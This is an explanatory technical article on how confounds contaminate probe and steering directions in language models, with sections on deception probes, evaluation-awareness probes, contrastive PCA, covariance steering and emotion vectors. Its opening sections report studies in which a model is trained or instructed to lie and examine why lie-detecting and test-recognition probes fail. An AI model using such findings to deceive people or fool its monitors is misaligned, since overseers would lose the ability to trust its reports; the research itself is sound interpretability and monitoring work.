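Sometimes the confound is another meaningful property of the input. For example, contrasting harmful and harmless requests mixes the model's representation of how harmful a request is with its tendency to decline.

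In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which two properties always agree in part of the data. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so neither letter can stand for truth.

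With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those trials might track either. A mean difference would have the same ambiguity. With a rival, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the probe's AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to 1.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for truth on the rival trials. A probe trained on both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still recoverable. The first probe's scores fit the prescribed answer rather than the truth. Treating it as a truth probe could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model had learned to hide the truth or no longer represented it.

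The comparison is weakened by the second probe having about twice as many training examples, and by the secret bit appearing in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In another version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance accuracy up to layer 16 and reached perfect accuracy in later layers, which counts against simple copying. However, the model in that version was instructed to deceive, and it didn't always lie to rivals.

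Validating a probe on more data of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Jayabahu had two probes for Llama 3.1 8B that both classified new ally trials perfectly. On the same rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The arithmetic is the same as for truth and negation, and the remedy is again to include cases that have one property but not the other. Here, that requires labelled examples of the model lying, which someone monitoring a model that has never been caught lying may not have.

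### Deceiving, or being told to deceive

Researchers often build deception probes by placing the same factual statement after two opposite instructions, commonly one to pretend to be an honest person and one to pretend to be a deceptive person. Subtracting one set of activations from the other leaves the effect of the instruction, which may or may not include anything that also occurs when a model deceives without being told to.

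In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in how well the probes worked, the layer 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

With the standard instructions, the average AUROC over ten deception datasets was 0.689. The AUROC was 0.984 on a dataset where the model was explicitly told to lie, but 0.374 on one where it was pressured to lie about facts. The standard probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset afterwards raised the average to 0.797.

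Natarajan and colleagues found that changing the instructions affects the probes' output, while changing the facts hardly does. They conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive, but a probe that responds only to the instructions would show the same pattern. In one of their examples, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson and truthfully answers a question about a faulty aircraft, but the standard probe flags the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may flag true answers as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

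They also built test sets for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and evasion. For 8 of them, a probe with matching instructions was among the three best. That is better than chance, but they also produced these examples by instructing the model, just in different words. Jayabahu provides a more direct control. Probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions when the reply inserted for the model contained no claim that could be true or false.

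A stricter test keeps the instructions the same and changes only the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) collected 8,916 answers to factual questions from three models, which responded both as ordinary assistants and in 15 roles that deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the role. The researchers then placed both answers after the role's prompt, so the prompt no longer revealed which one was true.

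They also built tests in which false answers score higher than true ones on a suspected confound. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt make a false answer more likely. In the compliance test, the prompt includes an instruction to answer in square brackets, and the model receives either a correct answer in round brackets or a wrong one in square brackets. The table shows AUROC in Llama 3.3 70B.

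| Contrast used to train the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the role's prompt | Likelihood test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions, same facts | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Honest and dishonest replies, read at the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
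| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| Similar facts, plus instructions to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first two probes learned from data in which the instructions differed along with honesty, and both fell below chance when the prompt was the same. The third learned from pairs with identical prompts, and its performance barely changed in that test. But its ranking almost completely reversed in the compliance test. Its training answers either repeated or contradicted information in the prompt, so even with identical prompts, the truthful answer was probably also the one that did what the prompt asked.

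von Klinski and colleagues designed the last probe to avoid this. In a third of its training examples, the prompt asks for a false answer, so there the true answer is the disobedient one. A mean difference computed from the same data would still be affected. If true answers comply in two thirds of cases and false ones in one third, p − q is 1/3, and a third of the compliance vector remains. The researchers used logistic regression, which can turn away from a direction that misclassifies some of the examples. Its perfect scores on the tests are unsurprising, since they made the training data with those confounds in mind, but its success with the role-play answers is better evidence.

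Other confounds remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all the tests for specific confounds, yet had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the role's prompt. The probe and the labels may also disagree partly because they reflect different definitions of lying. The researchers count a flat-earther's denial as a lie because the ordinary assistant would say otherwise, but a probe that follows the character's beliefs would not. More data can help if it separates the concept from its confounds. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that falsehood probes detected sabotage effectively and were still improving at 153,000 training examples.

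### Recognising a test, or its format

Researchers use similar contrasts to find out whether a model recognises that it is being tested, comparing its activations on test questions with those on ordinary requests. But standard tests tend to share a format, such as numbered questions with lettered options, so the difference in activations can reflect the format rather than the recognition.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested whether a probe for evaluation awareness was detecting format. The probe was trained on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to distinguish exam questions from chat requests of similar length, and it classified 98.8% of the exam questions as tests. It also classified 94.5% of chat requests as tests after a language model rewrote them as multiple-choice or structured word problems. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic tone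 had almost no effect, so the probe seems to detect layout rather than style.

Devbunova then trained a probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. It misclassified only 7.2% of the reformatted requests as tests, and correctly classified all of the informal test questions. This shows that mixing the formats removes the first confound, but it may not show that the new probe detects testing. The informal "tests" were opening lines from a dialogue dataset, and a reader could hardly tell from one such line that it came from a test. All the ordinary requests, reformatted or not, came from a single collection of chats, so the probe may have learned to recognise that collection instead.

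Small models also cite format when explaining their judgments. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to judge whether a prompt was a test and explain why. Models with fewer than 5 billion parameters cited the format or artificial-looking details over 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for models with around 12 billion. A model's stated reasons may not match what its activations encode, but the results suggest that format is a bigger confound in small models.

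Even careful matching can leave the wording as a confound. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs with the same task, length and style, which differed only in wording that indicated a test or ordinary use. The paper considers it unlikely that a probe built this way captures unrelated features. But the wording changes with the concept in every pair, so subtraction doesn't remove the wording difference.

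Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much a direction depends on the wording of the prompts. Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text in each. In ten models, directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37. A single task recovered a wording's direction almost exactly, so collecting more tasks would make the estimate precise but no less dependent on the wording.

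The choice of wording can change a study's conclusion. Noël used the direction from each wording pair to separate test questions from ordinary requests in four Qwen2.5 models, then checked whether the separation grew with model size. The correlation with size was positive for 21 of the pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the description of ordinary use moved it from +0.94 to −0.82. Two earlier studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fall within the range Noël obtained by varying the wording.

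Noël also ran a shuffled control on the directions from one of those studies, randomly reversing the signs of the differences from its 204 pairs before averaging them. This destroys any consistent meaning, yet the shuffled directions still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the score uses the layer with the best separation, so even a meaningless direction has many chances to do well. The test data were also easy to separate. A classifier that only counted words had an AUROC of 0.993, and the same kind of classifier did equally well at telling harmful from harmless requests.

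A shuffled control detects directions that are no better than chance, but it doesn't detect a marker. In the example at the start of this section, random reversals would remove the marker along with the concept, so the vector (4, 2) would easily outperform its shuffled versions.

New wordings are a better check for this kind of confound. According to Noël, 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wordings, 40% was specific to the way a prompt announced a test, and 32% to the way it suggested ordinary use. If the specific parts of different wordings are unrelated, a direction from one pair has a cosine of about 0.52 with the common part. Averaging over all 36 pairs would raise the cosine to about 0.83. But all of these prompts announce the test in words, so the common part may represent being told about a test rather than recognising one that nobody has mentioned.

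## Removing confounds from a direction

A researcher can remove a suspected confound before the subtraction by changing the inputs so that the confound no longer differs between the two sides. They can also remove it afterwards, by calculating which part of the vector comes from the confound and taking that part out. This second method can delete part of the concept too, which changing the inputs usually avoids.

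### Balancing the inputs

In the earlier example, sarcasm adds (1, 2) to an activation and an exclamation mark adds (3, 0). The simplest way to remove this confound is to delete every exclamation mark. A researcher can't delete a confound such as topic, because every text has a topic, but can give both sides of the contrast the same mix of topics. Training on statements together with their negations is a balanced design of this kind.

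When a confound is unevenly distributed in a dataset, comparing only texts that match on it can remove its effect. Suppose sarcasm shifts the activations by (1, 2) and a final exclamation mark shifts them by (3, 0). If 80 of 100 sarcastic texts end with the mark but only 20 of 100 sincere ones do, the mean difference is (1, 2) + 0.6 × (3, 0) = (2.8, 2). If we instead compute one mean difference among the texts with the mark and another among those without it, both are (1, 2), and so is their average. This estimate is noisier because one of the two groups in each comparison has only 20 texts. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) applies the same idea to questions that come with alternative answers. It computes a contrast within each question and then averages over the questions with equal weight, which reduces confounding by content.

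Balancing requires examples of every combination, and some may be rare. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the right and wrong answers by class to fix the vector that only pushed a model towards the word "contradiction", but they don't test this. Their model's failures were contradictions that it had called "entailment", so a balanced set would also need entailments that it had called "contradiction". However, it made only about 30 mistakes on 11,427 entailment items. They also suggest swapping the labels in the templates, which could supply the missing cases.

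A balanced design can also fail to remove all of the confound if the confound's effect depends on whether the concept is present. This may have happened with the answer letters.

### Measuring the confound separately

If every sarcastic text has an exclamation mark and no sincere one does, reweighting can't help, but a second contrast can. The researcher takes sincere texts with and without the mark and computes their mean difference, (3, 0). Subtracting this from the original vector recovers the concept exactly:

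(4, 2) − (3, 0) = (1, 2)

This works only if the researcher knows what the confound is and how unevenly it was spread, and if the confound adds the same vector to both kinds of text. Suppose the mark appears in 60% of the sarcastic texts and 40% of the sincere ones. The original vector is then (1.6, 2), which already has a cosine of 0.98 with the concept. The right correction is to subtract a fifth of the mark's vector, (0.6, 0). Subtracting all of it gives (−1.4, 2) and lowers the cosine to 0.48.

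When a difference seems to mix several concepts, *Contrastive Projection* (2026) recommends building a separate contrast for each suspected concept. The researcher averages activations over two sets of nouns, subtracts one average from the other, and checks which words the resulting direction makes the model favour. Projecting the original difference onto these directions shows which of them the difference contains. Adding each direction on its own then tests whether it affects the model's prediction.

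The projections can mislead if the directions overlap. The projection of (4, 2) onto the marker's direction has length 4, but the marker contributed only 3 of that and the concept contributed the other 1. Solving for both contributions together separates them correctly, but it requires a clean direction for the concept, which is what the researcher is trying to find.

### Projecting the confound out

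A researcher who knows the confound's direction but not its amount can remove everything along it. Let v be the measured vector, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span the confound directions. The cleaned vector is

(I − UUᵀ)v

where I is the identity matrix. The product UUᵀv is the part of v that lies along the confounds. In the example, U is (1, 0), and projecting it out of (4, 2) leaves (0, 2). This removes the marker's 3 units along with 1 unit that belonged to the concept.

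| Vector | Cosine with the concept | Score of a text with only the mark | Score of a text with only sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (4, 2) | 0.80 | 12 | 8 |
| Marker subtracted: (1, 2) | 1.00 | 3 | 5 |
| Marker projected out: (0, 2) | 0.89 | 0 | 4 |

The better correction depends on the purpose. Subtraction recovers what sarcasm adds to the activation, but with the resulting vector, an exclamation mark still raises the detector's score somewhat. Projection distorts the concept but keeps the mark from affecting the score, much as a classifier's weights can be insensitive to unrelated variation.

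If the concept has a cosine of c with a single confound direction, and that direction is the only contamination, the cleaned vector has a cosine of √(1 − c²) with the concept. Here c is 0.45, so the loss is small, but with c = 0.9 the cosine would be only 0.44. Projection can therefore do more harm than a mild confound. In the 60% and 40% case, projection also gives (0, 2), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the concept, compared with 0.98 for the uncorrected vector.

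Projecting out more directions can only remove more of the concept. Projecting out random directions would remove very little, since they are nearly perpendicular to it. The main directions of variation in real text are more likely to overlap with a concept. Researchers have used neutral text to find such directions and project them out of emotion vectors.

Yuan and Vlachos also suggest, but again do not test, projecting out the directions the output layer uses for the two labels. This would stop a vector from directly raising the score of "contradiction", but the layers after the steered one could still turn the rest of the vector into a preference for that word.

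### Contrastive principal component analysis

Projection requires a list of directions to remove. If the researcher has no such list but has other data that contain the unwanted variation, they can estimate the directions from those data. In 2018, Abid, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, proposed a general way to do this. Their method looks for directions with high variance in a target dataset and low variance in a background dataset. If the covariance matrices are C_X and C_Y, it finds the leading eigenvectors of

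C_X − αC_Y

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning. The leading eigenvectors here are the directions with the largest weighted difference in variance, where α sets the weight on the background.

Suppose the target data have variances of 9 and 4 along two coordinates, and the background data have variances of 8 and 1. Ordinary PCA picks the first coordinate. With α = 1, subtracting the background variances leaves 1 and 3, so the contrastive method picks the second.

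Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. Ordinary PCA mostly found variation in the grass, so the two digits were hard to tell apart. When they used other photographs of grass as the background dataset, with α = 2, the zeros and ones formed separate clusters. The background data must contain the nuisance but not the pattern of interest. If the background photographs had also contained zeros and ones, the method would have penalised variation between the digits too.

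*Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* (de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes the choice of α as a weakness. With α = 0.5 in the two-coordinate example, the differences are 5 and 3.5, so the first coordinate again ranks first. In a test on photographs of happy and angry faces, with neutral faces of the same people as the background, α = 0.2 produced two clear clusters that reflected skin colour. Only α = 1.7 separated the expressions, but its clusters were less distinct, so someone without labels could easily have chosen the α = 0.2 result instead.

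de Oliveira and colleagues replace α with a ratio, dividing the difference in variance by the total variance of both datasets along the same direction. In the example, this gives 1/17 for the first coordinate and 3/5 for the second, so the second wins with nothing to tune. The ratio becomes unstable where the total variance is close to zero. That is common when there are fewer texts than coordinates, as with most activation datasets, so their software excludes directions with no variance.

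When α is infinite, the method reduces to projection. It removes every direction in which the background varies at all and runs PCA on what is left, as *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) explains. With a smaller α, the method keeps a direction in which the background varies if the target varies enough along it.

### Contrastive covariance steering

Contrastive PCA finds directions of variation, but steering usually starts from a difference between averages. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, combine the two by using the contrastive directions as a filter on a mean difference. They call the method contrastive covariance steering. It needs labelled texts for several concepts, one of which is the target:

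1. Average each text's activations over its tokens, then average over the texts for each concept c. This gives the class mean μ_c.
2. Average the class means to get the grand mean μ_G, and compute how far the target's mean lies from it, δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.
3. Compute a scatter matrix for every concept, S_c = Σ_c + δ_cδ_cᵀ. The first part is the covariance within the concept's texts, and the second records how far their average lies from the grand mean.
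4. Subtract the average scatter of the other concepts, weighted by r, from the target's own: A_t = S_t − r × (average of the other S_c).
5. Take the k leading eigenvectors of A_t as the columns of W, and project the target's displacement onto them: v_t = WWᵀδ_t.

This filter keeps at most 32 directions out of thousands and deletes the rest, whereas ordinary projection removes only a few chosen directions.

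For a small example, suppose the concept lies along the second coordinate and topic along the first. The target's displacement is (3, 2), which has a cosine of only 0.55 with the concept. Its texts vary by 1 along each coordinate, while the other concepts have an average scatter of 20 along the topic coordinate and 1 along the other. With r = 1,

S_t = [[10, 6], [6, 5]]

A_t = [[−10, 6], [6, 4]]

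The leading eigenvector of A_t is about (0.35, 0.94). Projecting (3, 2) onto it gives (1.01, 2.74), which has a cosine of 0.94 with the concept. The filter removed most of the topic without topic labels because topic varies so much in the other concepts' texts.

The filter won't remove a confound that occurs only with the target. For example, if only the sarcastic texts end with exclamation marks, the other concepts don't vary along the exclamation-mark direction, so the filter doesn't penalise it. The filter even favours this direction, because the exclamation marks move the target's mean away from the grand mean.

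The filter can also delete part of the concept. For example, fear is unpleasant, and if the other concepts are emotions that range from pleasant to unpleasant, the method also penalises the direction along which they vary. The researchers tuned r separately for each target, and for 5 of the 21 combinations of emotion and model they chose zero, which switches the penalty off. In those cases the filter keeps the directions in which the target's activations lie furthest from the grand mean, even if other emotions share them.

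### A planted topic

Xenos and colleagues tested the filter by introducing a known confound. They took ten concepts from AxBench, Wu and colleagues' benchmark of 500 concepts, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups by their activations. They then built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and the other with about 90% of its examples from a single group.

With the natural mix, steering with the unfiltered displacement δ_t scored 0.565 on AxBench's scale from 0 to 2. With the skewed data, the results were:

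| Vector from the skewed data | Steering score |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.306 |
| Filtered by contrastive covariance steering | 0.543 |
| Known topic direction projected out | 0.583 |

The unfiltered vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so topic accounted for 72% of its squared length. Filtering reduced the cosine to 0.071. The filter recovered 86% of the improvement that came from projecting out the known topic, although it had no information about which topic the researchers had planted.

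The groups in this experiment were unmatched. Pairing texts on the same topic would have cancelled much of the topic difference, however skewed the dataset was. The experiment therefore shows that the filter can repair badly matched data, but not that it improves on well-matched pairs. The experiment also favors the method, because topic probably varies within the other concepts' texts too, as the method assumes. A marker planted only in the target concept's texts would be a harder test.

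### Results on the benchmarks

In the main comparison, contrastive covariance steering beat the six other steering methods on all four benchmarks for each of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The table shows the scores for Gemma 2 9B. The score for truthful answers is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, divided by 100.

| Benchmark | Unsteered | Mean difference | Contrastive covariance steering | Prompting |
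|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench (0 to 2) | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| Personality traits (0 to 100) | 60.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 | 70.4 |
| Emotions (0 to 100) | 23.2 | 78.9 | 89.4 | 76.7 |
| Truthful answers (0 to 100) | 79.5 | 84.8 | 92.2 | 71.9 |

On AxBench, prompting still beats the filtered vectors by 0.19 points in both Gemma and Llama 3.1 8B (0.97 against 0.78 in Llama). On the other three benchmarks, the filtered vectors beat prompting in every model, but the prompt was a short instruction, such as one to focus on incorporating the concept. A more carefully written prompt might have done better.

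Part of the lead over the mean difference comes from tuning. The researchers chose k and r separately for each concept, while the mean difference has no settings to tune. With k = 32 and r = 1 for every concept, the AxBench score in Gemma fell from 0.84 to 0.70, still well above the mean difference's 0.48. For 17 of the 50 AxBench concepts in Llama, the chosen k was 1. For these concepts, the steering direction is the leading eigenvector, and the mean displacement in step 5 only determines its sign.

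Filtering the displacement from the grand mean scored 0.36 to 0.47 points higher on AxBench than the mean difference. The filter added 0.17 to 0.19 points of that gain. The rest, about half or more, came from replacing the single concept-free comparison group with an average over many concepts.

On 20 AxBench concepts, most of the benefit came from the first 5 to 10 comparison concepts. The score peaked at 0.814 with 20 comparison concepts and declined with 50. A larger pool is more likely to include concepts related to the target, which could make the filter remove information needed to represent the target.

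Twenty-three people rated 296 responses to AxBench prompts without knowing which method had produced them, and they ranked five methods in the same order as the judge model. The advantage of contrastive covariance steering was much smaller when fluency and relevance scores had to be at least 1.6 out of 2. Only 11 of the 50 concepts met that threshold for every method and model. On those concepts, contrastive covariance steering improved on the unsteered models by 91%, and steering with principal components improved on them by 87%.

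### Filtering with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder already divides activations into many candidate features, so a researcher can try to keep the relevant ones. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this by comparing how strongly each feature is active, on average, on the two sides of the contrast. They kept the k features with the largest differences, set the others to zero, rebuilt the activations and computed the mean difference as usual. They also added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The result is

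Σ (a⁺ⱼ − a⁻ⱼ)·wⱼ + (e⁺ − e⁻)

The sum covers the k selected features. For feature j, a⁺ⱼ and a⁻ⱼ are its average strengths on the two sides, and wⱼ is its vector in the autoencoder's dictionary. The terms e⁺ and e⁻ are the averages of what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct on each side. Summing over all the features would give the original mean difference, so the method only drops the smallest terms from it.

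Keeping only the k autoencoder features that differ most between the two sets of inputs can remove chance differences but not a consistent confound. If exclamation marks appear only in the sarcastic inputs, their feature differs strongly and is kept. The method also deletes part of the concept if the autoencoder spreads that part over many weak features. The researcher doesn't have to name the confounds, but needs an autoencoder trained for the model and a value for k.

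Filtering brought modest gains. Zhao and colleagues measured how much steering raised the share of responses showing each of six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The average increase was 19.7 percentage points with the ordinary mean difference and between 19.0 and 23.3 with the filtered versions, depending on k. Steering for refusal was less effective with filtering at every k. Each behaviour had only 50 test prompts, so one response changes the result by two points. Amplifying the discarded features generally made steering less effective. This is consistent with those features being noise, but amplifying any unrelated vector might have had the same effect.

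*Disentangling Steering Vectors* trains a small autoencoder on the differences to find a few components that together make up the steering vector. The autoencoder has 16 features, about four of which are active for each difference. In one test, the positive texts were questions and answers about medical research, and the negative texts were general instructions and responses. In Qwen2.5-7B, the components included cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Steering with one component produced more consistent changes than steering with the whole mean difference, although part of the improvement came from selecting the best components afterwards.

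With this approach, the researcher can look for confounds after computing the vector. One component in Llama 3.1 8B was frequent use of the word "patients", which a researcher might want to remove from a vector for medicine. The researcher has to decide what to remove without the autoencoder's help, because the choice depends on the intended concept. For example, discussion of research findings is a confound in a vector for medicine but belongs in a vector for medical papers.

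### Separating correlated concepts in images

Sometimes the confound is another concept that the researcher has already labelled. In photographs of celebrities, neckties and moustaches often occur together, so the mean difference for neckties contains some moustache. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, trained the directions for all 40 labelled attributes together and penalised overlap between them. They minimised

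L + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L measures how badly the directions describe what each attribute adds to the activations. Each row of C is one attribute's direction, so CCᵀ contains the cosines between all pairs. The penalty is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. Two directions with a cosine of 0.6 add 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, because each pair appears twice in CCᵀ. A further weight lets the researcher penalize chosen pairs more heavily.

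Adding the original necktie direction in an image-generating model could also give the edited faces moustaches and glasses. The adjusted direction added the necktie with much less of this side effect. In a second test, the researchers put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, then trained a classifier for blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and a tenth of those without one. The ordinary timestamp direction therefore included 40% of the box's effect and some of the effect of blond hair. Removing this direction from the classifier's activations made the classifier only slightly less dependent on the timestamp and considerably less accurate on pictures without one. Removing the adjusted direction gave good accuracy on pictures with and without a timestamp.

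The method pushes directions to be perpendicular, whether or not the network represents the attributes that way. Smiling raises the cheeks, so overlapping directions for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" may be useful to a network. Making them perpendicular would then remove relevant information from at least one. In the experiments, some directions became better at detecting their attribute and others became worse, with "young" declining the most. When α was very large, the directions were nearly perpendicular but much worse at detecting the attributes.

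The same labels allow a less restrictive correction. A researcher could compare people with and without neckties among those who have no moustache, do the same among those who have one, and average the two differences. This balances the moustaches while still allowing the necktie and moustache directions to overlap. But with 40 attributes, many combinations would have few pictures or none, so the researcher would have to choose which attributes to balance.

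## Emotion vectors: one case followed from construction to challenge

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) combine most of the steps described so far. They built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, then used them to read the model's activations and change its choices. They do not claim that the model feels anything. Other researchers have since tested many of these steps, and they dispute whether a vector for sadness represents sadness or the words and events that usually come with it.

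### From stories to vectors

The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 paragraph-long stories on each of 100 topics, which made 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. In each story, a character feels the emotion. The researchers told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, sensations, dialogue and circumstances. They read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the stories conveyed the intended feeling.

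They then ran the same model on the stories and computed the vectors in four steps:

1. They averaged each story's activations over its tokens, starting at the 50th, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
2. They averaged the results over all the stories for each emotion.
3. From each emotion's average, they subtracted the average over all 171 emotions.
4. They ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, found the largest principal components of those activations (enough to explain 50% of the variance), and projected them out of every vector.

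Most of their results come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

### Why the topics cancel without matched pairs

No story in this design has a partner that differs only in emotion. The topics cancel anyway, because every emotion has the same 100 topics in equal numbers. Suppose topic k contributes bₖ to an activation and emotion e contributes vₑ on average. If b̄ is the average of the topic contributions, and noise averages out, the average for emotion e is

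μₑ = b̄ + vₑ

The b̄ is the same for every emotion. Subtracting the average over all emotions therefore removes it:

μₑ − μ̄ = vₑ − v̄

Here v̄ is the contribution of the average emotion. As with re-paired texts, the result depends only on the group averages. The subtraction also removes Claude's general style of writing fiction.

Plot details that tend to accompany an emotion remain. Whatever the assigned topic, a desperate character is more likely than a calm one to have lost a job or to owe money. When the researchers checked which words each vector makes the model favour, the "desperate" vector raised the scores of "desperate" and "urgent", but also of "bankrupt", which describes a common reason for desperation rather than part of the feeling.

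### What the neutral text is for

Balancing the topics makes them cancel in the estimate of the vector, but a new text has its own background, which can still affect its score. Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that features unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their scores. The fourth step therefore projects out the main directions of neutral text. This reduced some of the fluctuation from one token to the next, although the main findings also held with the uncleaned vectors.

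In the original stories, each vector generally scored highest on passages that express its emotion or let a reader infer it. The researchers take this as a sign that the vectors mainly represent emotions, but add that the vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds".

### Scenarios, doses and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the vectors on 12 messages that a user might send, each written to suggest an emotion without naming it. In one, somebody is breaking into the user's apartment, and in another, the user's dog died that morning. The researchers measured the activation just before the model's reply, and the vector for the intended emotion generally responded strongly. The "loving" vector also responded to all 12 messages, perhaps because the model was about to write something sympathetic. If so, the activation reflects the coming reply as well as the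 user's situation.

These messages don't name the emotion, but they use words associated with it. The angry user writes "I want to scream", and the guilty one feels "terrible". A second test changed only the number in sentences such as "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", from a safe dose to a dangerous one. The vectors' scores changed with the dose, so the model must have combined the number with the drug and the unit. However, a representation of danger could produce the same result as one of fear.

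The third test compared the vectors with the model's stated preferences. The researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, and turned the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded each vector's score on the words describing the activity. Across the activities, the Elo rating correlated at 0.71 with the "blissful" score and at −0.74 with the "hostile" score. The activities came from eight categories, including "helpful", "aversive" and "unsafe", so part of each correlation may come from broad differences between the categories.

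To test whether the vectors affect the choices, the researchers added them to the words describing half of the activities and left the other half unchanged. Each added vector was half as long as a typical activation. The "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being preferred would then have a 77% chance with "blissful" and a 15% chance with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of steering with a vector had a correlation of 0.85 with the correlation found for that vector in the previous step.

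Because the two vectors had opposite effects, the result can't come just from disrupting the model with a large change to its activations. The model also answered with a letter, A or B, so the vectors didn't work just by making emotion words more likely. But bliss and hostility differ in pleasantness, and a single direction for pleasantness could produce much the same pattern across all 35 vectors. The experiment is good evidence that the model uses something in these vectors when it chooses, but weaker evidence that it uses a separate representation of each emotion.

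### Replications in open models

The closest replication is Hollowell's *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026). Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write another 205,200 stories from the original prompt, then ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a base model with no chat training. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models with only nine stories per emotion, and ran each model on its own stories and the other's.

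Like the original study, both studies ran PCA on the 171 vectors. The table shows how well the first component matched human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second matched human ratings of arousal (how excited or agitated the person feels).

| Model that read the stories | Model that wrote them | Valence correlation | Arousal correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
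| Gemma 2 27B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Each figure in the last four rows comes from its best layer, and those rows use a different set of human ratings, so small differences from the first two rows mean little. Valence appeared in every case. Arousal depended heavily on the source of the stories, and it was clearer in both models with Gemma's stories. van der Ben and colleagues suspect that these contain more cues to arousal but have not checked. When Hollowell repeated the analysis of Gemma 2 27B with random sets of 27 emotions, the median correlation for arousal fell from 0.67 to 0.43, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated.

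Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that the source of the examples matters in models that process both text and images. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, they built vectors for six emotions from three sets of stories and four sets of images. They ranked the distances between the emotions in each set of vectors and compared the rankings. The median correlation was 0.95 across different models with the same source, but 0.66 across different sources with the same model. One collection of photographs, in which the vector for disgust lay unusually close to the one for happiness, accounts for much of the drop.

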